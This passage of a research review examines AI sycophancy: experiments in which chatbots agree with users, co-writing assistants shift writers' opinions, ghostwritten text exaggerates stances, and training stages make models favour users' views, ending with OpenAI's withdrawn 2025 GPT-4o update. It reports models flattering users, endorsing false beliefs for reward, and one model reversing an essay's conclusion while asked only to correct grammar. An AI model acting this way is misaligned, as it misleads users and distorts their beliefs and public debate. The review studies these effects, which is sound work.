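Together, the models imply that a hidden slant should mislead people more than an equally strong slant they requested. The tenant who asks for a one-sided page knows more than the warned user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, because she doesn't have to work out how often the assistant is selecting evidence. She can treat the page as a lawyer's brief, while a user who gets the same page in reply to a neutral question may take it for a summary of the evidence.

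None of these experiments compared the same text with and without a request, so this is an inference. The condition "equally strong" also matters, because a page of pure advocacy leaves out more than a mildly sycophantic answer does. A reader who corrects for only half of a large slant may end up further from the truth than one who misses a small slant entirely.

The advantage also disappears if the tenant forgets where an argument came from. Months later, she may remember a striking figure about evictions but not that she had asked for evidence on only one side, so the slant is effectively hidden from her. If she forwards the page to a neighbour without the prompt, the neighbour doesn't see the slant from the start.

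She may also overestimate how hard the arguments were to find. Suppose she allows for the selection but thinks the assistant chose its three points from a pool of four instead of ten. The chance that at least three of four points favour H is 0.652 if H is true and 0.179 if it is false, so her belief would rise to 0.85, nearly as high as if she had ignored the selection. People used to human advocates may easily make this mistake, because a person usually has to work to produce a fluent page of arguments. An assistant can produce one without that effort, so its fluency is poor evidence that the position is right.

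## Do conversations that favour the user's view harden it?

Researchers have mostly tested slants that were hidden from users, which should mislead people more than equally strong slants they asked for. In the experiments on slanted conversations, the slant came from the researchers' instructions or the model's own habits. These experiments test sycophancy, so their results apply only loosely to users who request one side of an argument, such as a tenant who asks for the case for rent control.

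### Chatbots told to agree about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes each experiment. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot had instructions to validate the participant's view of gun control, and another's to question it. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a fourth talked about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

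Conlon and Schwardmann report that people became more extreme and more certain after talking to a chatbot instructed to agree with them, and less extreme and less certain after talking to one instructed to disagree. They add that these chatbots shifted attitudes only "sometimes", and that chatbots without instructions had no effect. So a brief conversation can harden a political view, but in these experiments it did so only when researchers had told the chatbot to agree.

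In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some of the agreeing chatbots gave facts for the participant's side, while others only validated the participant. Rathje and colleagues divided the disagreeing chatbots in the same way, and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to check that the results didn't depend on one company's model. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain participants' views were, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

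Other research also suggests that chatbots persuade people through information. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes experiments in which chatbots argued about subjects such as climate change and public sector pay. Arguments packed with information persuaded people most, though the most persuasive ones also tended to be the least accurate.

Flattery may not be the main problem with agreeable assistants. If a tenant asks for a page arguing her side on rent control, it may contain no compliments, but it will be full of one-sided facts. She does at least know that they are one-sided.

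The participants mostly didn't notice the agreeing chatbots' bias. They rated those chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, much as Sharma, Liao and Xiao's participants failed to notice a slant in their own favour. They also preferred the agreeing chatbots when they could choose. After talking to one, they rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

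### Thirty decisions with and without advice

Conlon and Schwardmann studied people's choices rather than their beliefs. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each worked through ten tasks from a set of 30. In one task they decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. In others they invested money, estimated a tax bill, or rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation. Real money depended on the answer in 24 of the 30.

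Participants began each task by saying which way they were leaning. In about a third of the tasks, they then decided without any conversation, as a control. In another third, they first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, running on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In the rest, they talked to a version that was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Conversations opened with an editable, pre-written message that stated the participant's leaning.

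Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, and 38 per cent opposed it. In all 30 tasks, it also agreed with users more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticised them.

Yet its advice brought people's choices closer together. Without a conversation, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, they were 0.81 apart, about a fifth closer, because each side had moved about 0.11 towards the other. People in the no-chat group had also declared a leaning, so second thoughts about a hasty first answer can't explain the difference.

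The extra instruction raised the share of supporting considerations from 62 to 77 per cent and removed nearly all of this convergence. The camps ended about 1.00 standard deviation apart, a gap statistically indistinguishable from the one among people who had no conversation. More sycophancy therefore pushed people towards their own side, but only enough to cancel what they had learned from the chatbot.

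The figure of 0.22 probably overstates convergence a little. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and if nearly everyone who leans towards an option also picks it, any confusion that a conversation adds can only move choices towards the other option. When Conlon and Schwardmann measured certainty instead of choice in those three tasks, the overall convergence fell to 0.13. But confusion can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

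Most experts expected the opposite result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related subjects, and 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive choices further apart. Only 10 per cent expected convergence at least as large as the experiment found. The experts had just been asked how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have made them think more about the danger.

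### Learning from a slanted adviser

The most likely reason choices converged is that the chatbot told people things they hadn't thought of. Choices converged more in conversations where it raised a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more objective facts. Longer conversations didn't produce more convergence, so extra time to think was probably not the cause. Of the three signs of sycophancy that Conlon and Schwardmann measured, the balance of arguments was the strongest predictor and flattery the weakest. This agrees with what Rathje and colleagues found about facts and validation, though their chatbots moved people in the opposite direction.

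In the 30 decisions, supporting and opposing arguments were linked to shifts of about the same size. Supporting arguments might be expected to have less influence, since a person has probably heard them before, but the tasks may have been too unfamiliar for that. One task was to divide training time between two imaginary horses, and few participants can have had arguments ready about that, whereas the tenant has probably heard about displaced families many times.

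The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident that they had chosen well. Greater certainty is entrenchment in one sense, but these people grew surer of choices that had moved away from their starting point, sometimes towards the right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked how sure people were that the best choice lay on one side of a threshold rather than the other, and the two camps didn't move apart on that measure either (−0.05 standard deviations, p = 0.18). This is some evidence against the pattern in Batista and Griffiths' model, where users grow certain of whatever they first suggested.

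### What users want and what companies supply

Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people prefer a more sycophantic chatbot. If they did, companies might supply one, and the convergence could disappear outside the laboratory. Participants could ask for the same chatbot or a different one in a later task, knowing that their choice might count. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic version again, and rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. These differences are tiny, and the first was only marginally significant.

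The participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments seem to have wanted the opposite, since they chose chatbots that agreed with them over ones that disagreed. The two findings are compatible if people like an adviser who is mostly on their side but get little from extra support. A company competing for such users would have reason to make its assistant agreeable, but not to keep making it more agreeable.

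Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading consumer products in September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. Nearly three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none matched the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy has not changed significantly since 2024 (−0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.77).

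This evidence covers only a model's first reply to someone facing a decision. It doesn't cover long political conversations, in which the chatbots in *AI Pandering* often drifted towards their simulated users' views. It also doesn't show what companies will do next, though it counts against the idea that competition has been steadily making assistants more sycophantic.

Participants in this experiment did not seek out AI most on the questions where it does most harm. The chatbot reduced disagreement at least as much on the tasks for which they wanted a conversation as on the others. Participants who used AI at least weekly also converged more than the rest (p = 0.02), perhaps because they had learned to expect a slant and allow for it.

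### Quarrels with other people

The strongest evidence of harm concerns personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

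People who got the affirming reply felt more in the right than those who got a critical one, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in their own. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent. Half of them apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person, compared with three-quarters of those who got a critical reply.

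Cheng and colleagues compared the agreeing chatbot with one that disapproved. They had no neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. The difference of 1.04 points could therefore mean that the agreeing chatbot hardened people's views, that the critical one softened them, or both. The experiments show that the kind of adviser a person consults matters a good deal, but not that someone who talks to an agreeable chatbot ends up more stubborn than someone who talks to nobody.

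The agreement itself was realistic. When Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. The affirming replies also rarely mentioned the other person's point of view. An assistant told only one side of a quarrel has no independent facts about it, so it can't easily add useful information along with the flattery, as the chatbot in the 30 decisions did.

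In the experiment that measured how objective people found the adviser, affirming replies had a larger effect on those who saw it as objective. The tenant has little reason to see a slanted page she requested as objective, which suggests that it would sway her less. This evidence is indirect, because people who find an adviser objective may differ in other ways too. A more general reason for distrust didn't reduce the effect. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, people trusted the AI less, but its agreement affected them just as much.

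Participants also rated the agreeing chatbots' replies as better and more trustworthy, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to return with similar questions. Repeat visits could keep the cycle in the four-step claim going even if each conversation changed beliefs only slightly.

### Ordinary conversations about policy

People who ask an assistant about politics normally get a model that nobody has told to agree or disagree. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested six such models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, with 4,088 Americans. Three-quarters of the participants discussed proposals on a subject such as tax, climate policy, voting rules or how chatbots should behave. The rest talked to the same models about travel. The study used 65 proposals, which participants rated from 0 to 10.

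Hewitt and colleagues chose these proposals because earlier deliberative polls had covered them. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them argue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Few people would object to opinions changing this way, so the polls are a standard for judging whether a chatbot's influence is healthy.

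The conversations passed half of the test. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations (p = 0.02 for American politics and p = 0.01 for policy on chatbots), and no such pattern appeared in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues found the same pattern when they separately analysed people from different parties and people with different starting opinions. If the chatbots had only repeated users' views back to them, supporters and opponents of a proposal should have moved in opposite directions.

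But the conversations didn't bring people's opinions closer together as the polls had. The spread of opinion (the standard deviation of the ratings) shrank by 0.13 points in the polls, but after the conversations it grew by 0.11 points on American politics and 0.10 on chatbots. The average distance between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points in the polls and didn't change significantly after the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

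The wider spread isn't strong evidence of entrenchment. The increase didn't differ reliably from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), and spread can grow without anyone's existing view hardening. Suppose four people rate a rent cap 2, 5, 5 and 8, which gives a standard deviation of 2.1. If the two undecided people move to 3 and 7, the standard deviation rises to 2.5, although the two who already had a view haven't moved.

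These results also show the limits of judging chatbots by what they write. In the Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch compared popular chatbots' positions with the public's and found that all of the chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions. But that comparison doesn't show whether readers changed their minds. Hewitt and colleagues measured readers' opinions and found them no closer together.

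### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are set side by side.

| Study | What the AI did | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Followed instructions to agree | Chat about pets | Political attitudes | More extreme, more certain |
| Rathje and colleagues | Had no special instructions | Chat about pets | Political attitudes | No effect |
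| Conlon and Schwardmann | Resembled ChatGPT | No chat | Decisions | Opposing camps 0.22 SD closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Followed instructions to be more supportive | No chat | Decisions | No reliable change |
| Cheng and colleagues | Took the user's side | AI that criticised the user | Feeling in the right | 1.04 points higher in live chats |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Had no instructions to take a side | Chat about travel | Views on policy | Spread not reliably wider |

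Three studies had people discuss a question with a roughly standard assistant and compared them with people who hadn't discussed it with an AI. None clearly showed that the assistant hardened people's views. Studies did find hardening when researchers told the chatbot to agree with users, or when they compared an agreeing chatbot with a critical one.

Comparing an agreeing chatbot with a critical one will exaggerate how much agreement hardens views, because criticism has its own effect. The disagreeing chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments made people less extreme and less certain, so the agreeing ones would seem to harden views more when compared with them than when compared with the chat about pets.

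The choice of comparison group can't fully explain why results differ. Rathje and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann both told chatbots to support the user and compared those users with a group that had no conversation on the subject, but only Rathje and colleagues found hardening. One reason may be how strongly the chatbots favoured the user. In the more supportive version of the decision experiment, nearly a quarter of the considerations still went against the user, and a chatbot told to affirm someone's stance on abortion may have offered fewer opposing considerations.

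The topic may matter more. Many people have held a view on abortion or gun control for years and share it with friends and a party, so they have a reason to defend it with facts that favour their side. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may do more harm where identity is involved. Their data provide little support for this, since the ordinary chatbot's effect was about the same on moral tasks as on others. But whether to send part of $3 to a stranger is a mild moral question that isn't tied to party membership.

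The studies also measured different outcomes. A person gives up nothing by moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" after a pleasant conversation, while most of the 30 decisions required giving something up. Someone could form a more extreme opinion and still act as before, or keep her opinion but learn something that changed what she did. The tenant might feel more strongly about rent control after a supportive conversation without being more likely to vote in a local referendum on it. None of the four main studies measured both political attitudes and the behaviour that should follow from them.

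### How long it lasts, and whether search would do the same

All of these attitudes and decisions were measured within minutes of a conversation, which is too soon to tell a passing mood from a lasting change. In a longer study of a related question, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) found that chatbots designed to reduce polarisation still affected people's political views a month later. The chatbots did about as well as a fixed text, which suggests that the content mattered more than the conversation.

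In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five experiments with 3,075 people, including a three-week study. They found that sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships. If dealing with other people starts to feel like hard work, users may have fewer conversations in which someone disagrees with them. This could make their views more one-sided, though more slowly and less directly than reading one-sided facts would, and a test given right after a political chat couldn't detect it.

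For most users, the realistic alternative to an assistant is a search engine, and the only direct comparison here found little difference between the two. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), participants used either a chatbot or a search engine to look into debated topics. Similar shares of each group strengthened, weakened or reversed their attitudes, and the groups ended up almost equally certain (4.37 with the chatbot and 4.36 with the search engine). They also learned similar numbers of new arguments, on average 2.77 with the chatbot and 2.58 with the search engine. The chatbot wasn't instructed to take anyone's side, so the study tests ordinary use, in which an assistant seems no more likely than search to harden or loosen views.

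### The nearest thing to a one-sided request

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to ask an assistant for one side and then measures what they believe. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. They told 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling. 469 of them argued with an AI that took the opposite side, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Those who argued against their own view with the AI therefore read its defence of what they already believed, and the AI was openly taking a side.

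People who defended their own view against the AI moved further towards the other side than those who heard the AI defend it for them (d = 0.20). The gap in how they felt about people on each side also shrank more (d = 0.21).

The people who heard their own view defended can tell us more about the tenant, and they showed no clear sign of hardening. Their feelings about the other side changed about as much as those of people who wrote an essay against their own view without an AI (p = 0.68), and their position on the issue moved no further than the essay writers' did. However, they reported less understanding of the other side's perspective straight after the exercise (d = 0.53), so the AI's arguments may have made it harder to see the issue as an opponent would. With so few essay writers, these comparisons could miss a moderate effect. Unlike the tenant, these people were also writing the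 case against their own side while they read the case for it, which may have offset any effect of the AI's arguments.

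## Does arguing a side with an assistant's help persuade the person who argues?

The tenant may want her page on rent control for a letter to a councillor, a comment under a news story or a speech at a residents' meeting, rather than for her own reading. Someone who sends an argument under her own name is its author as well as its reader, and people can persuade themselves by arguing a side.

### Persuaded by one's own speech

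In experiments published in 1954 and 1956, Irving Janis and Bert King had people improvise a speech for a view they rejected, and the speakers' private opinions moved towards that view. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports that these speakers changed their minds more than people who only heard the speech or who read out a prepared one.

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for this effect, known as self-persuasion. A person who has to defend a position looks for arguments in its favour and, for a while, stops looking for others. She picks arguments that she herself finds convincing. She also remembers arguments better if she produced them, and accepts them more readily because they seem to be her own.

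Just thinking about a subject, without making a speech, may be enough to make attitudes to it more extreme. Abraham Tesser argued in 1978 that extended thought does this because people bring their thoughts into line with one another. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) cited his work as a reason to expect that repeatedly expressing an attitude would also make it more extreme. The effect seems to depend on the kind of thinking, though. In Min's dissertation *Message-induced polarization and depolarization* (2005), merely thinking about a topic made people's attitudes slightly more extreme, while analysing the reasons for their attitudes made those attitudes slightly less extreme.

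An assistant can change how much of this work the tenant does. It can act as a ghostwriter, writing text for her to approve; as an opponent, arguing against her while she writes her own replies; or as a coach, commenting on a draft she writes herself. But most experiments have tested a mixture, in which the person and the assistant take turns writing parts of the same text.

### Finishing the writer's sentences

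The first large experiment of this kind is now mainly of historical interest because its assistant ran on GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue either for or against social media.

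People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The effect on survey answers was d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect on the text (0.5).

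Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any of the assistant's suggestions, and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from them. Only 10 per cent of those who shared the assistant's opinion noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid".

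This experiment shows that people move towards an assistant's position, but it can't establish whether people who already liked social media became surer of their view. Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistant's slant at random and asked people about their earlier views only after the task, when the assistant had already shifted those answers too.

Naaman, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published a larger follow-up in March 2026, comprising two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who didn't see them. The shift appeared even among people who accepted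 none of the suggestions. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* adds that live suggestions moved people more than the same arguments shown as a fixed list.

The arguments were more persuasive when people met them while writing than when they saw them in the list, so the arguments alone can't explain the effect. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for the reason by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and by analysing 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Suggestions tended to arrive while writers were still working out what they thought. Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they wanted to say.

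Participants often had a low standard for agreeing with a suggestion. One man who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another participant accepted a general sentence about connecting people around the world, felt it needed support, and added examples from his own life. Adding them was close to what Janis and King's speakers did, since he was finding his own reasons for a claim the AI had suggested. People who disliked a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal, so the AI's suggestion still determined their topic.

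The logs fit these accounts. People accepted about 31 per cent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, because reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Bhat and colleagues also found that the more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it. This is weaker evidence, because the assistant was continuing the writer's own text and would naturally suggest more about topics the writer had already raised.

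The follow-up also tested warnings, and warned participants moved as far as the others. "We told people before, and after, to be careful", Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, "and nothing helped". The warning seems to have been general, since Science News compares it to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. General warnings also did little in the older studies of biased judgement, where naming the missing side worked much better. A tenant who has typed "argue for rent control" knows which side is missing, so she should be able to allow for the slant, but she may not think about it while she is deciding between two phrases.

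### The ghostwriter

When an assistant writes the whole letter, the tenant does almost none of the work that produces self-persuasion. She is more like the people who read out a prepared speech, whose views changed less than those of the people who improvised. On that reasoning, a case the assistant wrote for her own side should harden her view less than one she had worked out herself.

The same reasoning applies to a student whose teacher has told her to defend a position she rejects. Writing the essay herself might bring her closer to that position, and she may miss that effect if an assistant writes it for her.

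But people often adopt a ghostwriter's text as their own rather than just reading it out. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals, as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these. Participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion, but did so only 23 per cent of the time, and mostly in small ways. In 63 per cent of cases, they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, most commonly because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

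To readers who didn't know about the AI, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, in the versions written with AI help than in those written without it. Most writers had said that they didn't want AI to make them look more extreme. Warning a new group of writers about this didn't change how often they edited the AI-assisted text or how often they preferred it.

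Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the writers, but not whether the writers' own opinions changed. There is reason to suspect that they might. People partly infer what they think from what they have done, which for the tenant includes signing the letter. Albarracín and Wyer (2000) describe two kinds of theory about how past behaviour affects later decisions. In one, people notice what they did and try to justify it. In the other, the behaviour influences them with hardly any thought. Either process could lead the tenant to treat an exaggerated letter as an accurate statement of her view. Signing it would also commit her publicly, and commitment strengthened people's preference for information that supported their views in the experiments that Hart and colleagues pooled.

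AI models that write for people don't always exaggerate the writer's stance. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Neutral essays were nearly 70 per cent more common among people who had the model write much of their text. These people chose to rely on it heavily, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Röttger and colleagues also always gave the model the writer's stance, whereas someone with an open essay question can ask for an answer without taking a stance. The tenant's request for a case in favour is closer to what Röttger and colleagues tested.

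Even light editing by a model can change the position a text takes. Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for them because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. A Claude model told to correct only the grammar wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) likewise found that models add their own slant when they draft or improve social media posts.

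A ghostwritten text may affect its readers more than its author. Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs from their study to 7,996 new readers, and the AI-assisted ones moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones. The advantage came from the paragraphs in which the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and where it had changed little, the text was no more persuasive. A councillor who receives fifty AI-assisted letters gets filtered evidence, and the writers seem more certain than they are.

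Röttger and colleagues reduced the exaggeration by having the model write several versions and automatically picking the one closest to the writer's stance, which cut the effect on perceived extremity by 55 per cent. Telling the model to preserve the stance didn't work. With the selected versions, writers preferred the AI's text in 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent, because those versions also sounded less clear and confident. Companies that compete on how much users like the text therefore have little reason to use this method.

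### The opponent

When an assistant takes the other side, the user has to compose her own arguments and answer objections. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 oppose every participant, whether the participant was defending their own view or arguing against it. Participants imagined they were talking to an outspoken acquaintance at a party. The chatbot opened with a provocative remark, and the exchange typically lasted about 16 minutes. The chatbot tried to win some conversations and looked for common ground in others.

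Janis and King's evidence suggests that playing devil's advocate should soften people's views more than defending what they already believe, and Zhu and colleagues expected it to reduce hostility between the two sides more as well. Instead, defending one's own side softened views and reduced hostility slightly more. People who did this also moved further towards the other side than people who defended their own side in an essay written alone (d = 0.43, p = 0.017).

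This is poor evidence that help with one's own side is harmless, because the AI always argued against whichever side the participant took. Those who defended their own view therefore spent a quarter of an hour reading good arguments for the other one, and Zhu and colleagues attribute their change of view partly to those arguments. A tenant whose assistant drafts her letter reads arguments for her own side instead.

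The experiment also can't separate the effect of what people wrote from the effect of what they read, since the two always changed together. In addition, 17 per cent of the devil's advocates failed to argue the side they had been given. The essay groups could have isolated the effect of writing, but they were too small for a confident answer. The essay writers may simply have changed their views less, so the figure of 0.43 doesn't mean that writing alone hardened anyone's view.

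Devil's advocacy may have helped later. Participants returned two weeks after the first session to argue about a different issue. In an exploratory analysis, those who had argued against their own view with the AI now scored 0.58 points higher on a questionnaire about how readily they usually see things from other people's perspectives (d = 0.17). Zhu and colleagues suggest that people forgot the AI's reassuring arguments sooner than the ones they had struggled to write themselves. Only 350 of the 527 participants came back, and the comparison with people who had worked without an AI relied on ten of them.

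The gains from defending one's own side were narrow. Opinions on three other issues didn't change, and by the second session people's feelings about the two sides had returned to their starting point, though the questions were then about a new issue.

Other evidence on AI opponents is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which a conversation with GPT-4, tailored to the participant, reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 20 per cent. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, by contrast, people hardly changed their minds and the chatbots conceded.

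### The coach

Coaching has the least evidence behind it. *ArguMentor* (2024), which presents a tool for reading opinion pieces alongside counter-arguments, cites work by Argyle and colleagues in which an AI assistant's suggestions improved political conversations online. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* describes another system, ArgueTutor, which points out sentences in a user's text that need better logic. Improvements in conversation or argument don't show whether users came to hold their own beliefs more strongly.

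In theory, coaching could entrench a belief more than ghostwriting does. The tenant still finds the arguments, chooses the words and regards the result as her own, so all the causes of self-persuasion remain. A coach that only asks her for a stronger example or a firmer conclusion would keep her searching on one side. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before turning to AI. This helps keep the ideas his own, and in Röttger and colleagues' study the AI changed readers' impressions about half as much when it started from a full paragraph as from bullet points. However, writing first doesn't introduce arguments from the other side.

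A coach could do that by asking what a landlord would say in reply, without staging a debate as some tools with several AI characters do. In Brenner and colleagues' study, students became much less biased after being asked a single question about how strong the missing arguments were likely to be. The tenant would have a practical reason to answer, since a councillor may well raise the same objection.

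## Would less sycophancy or balanced answers by default help?

The tenant can get a one-sided answer because the assistant favours her opinion without being asked, because she words her question narrowly, or because she asks for only one side. No single remedy covers all three. Less sycophancy would stop the assistant from favouring her opinion unasked, and a balanced default would broaden its answers to narrow questions, but neither would change the one-sided page she asked for. The assistant could still add a caveat to that page or offer to write the landlords' case.

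### Why models agree with their users

Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training), then train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the assistant so that its answers earn higher rewards. If people prefer answers that agree with the user, those answers earn higher rewards.

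*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates how much difference such a reward can make. In an idealised version of preference training, the probability of each possible answer is scaled in proportion to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher-reward answers. If endorsing a user's false belief earns d more reward than correcting it, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(βd). When βd is 1, a model that endorsed the belief in 30 per cent of its answers before training would do so in 54 per cent afterwards, as the odds rise from 0.43 to 1.16. A model that started at 1 per cent would reach only 2.7 per cent. Rewarding agreement therefore matters most where a model could easily have answered either way, as on many political questions.

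Reward models don't always score agreement higher. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches made the model's replies more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

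Much of the sycophancy may also start before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models whose developers had published a copy after each training stage. In one test, a user described their background and beliefs, then asked the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language technology. The table shows how often the model chose the user's position.

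| Model | After pre-training | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models abandoned correct answers when a user objected, and whether they validated people too readily in personal advice. Three tests on each of three models gave nine comparisons. In all nine, the model's sycophancy score after training on the example answers was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 points.

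To find the source of sycophancy, Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanied agreement, and checked that strengthening or weakening it changed how sycophantic the model was. They measured how strongly each set of training data activated the pattern. For every model, the four sets that activated it most were collections of example answers. They conclude that developers, who choose those examples, may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' tastes are.

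The two papers are compatible, because preference training can strengthen a tendency that began earlier. On the opinion test, the closest to a conversation about rent control, training after the example-answer stage raised sycophancy by 9 points in Tülu 3 and 14 in OLMo 3. Most of OLMo 3's increase came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check. A company that stopped using people's ratings would probably still have a sycophantic model.

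### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

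Shapira and colleagues suspect that thumbs-up ratings from the users who wrote the prompts produce more sycophancy than ratings from independent raters would, because a user with a mistaken belief may favour an answer that shares it. They haven't tested this.

OpenAI's pre-launch checks missed the problem. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test specifically for sycophancy and released the update.

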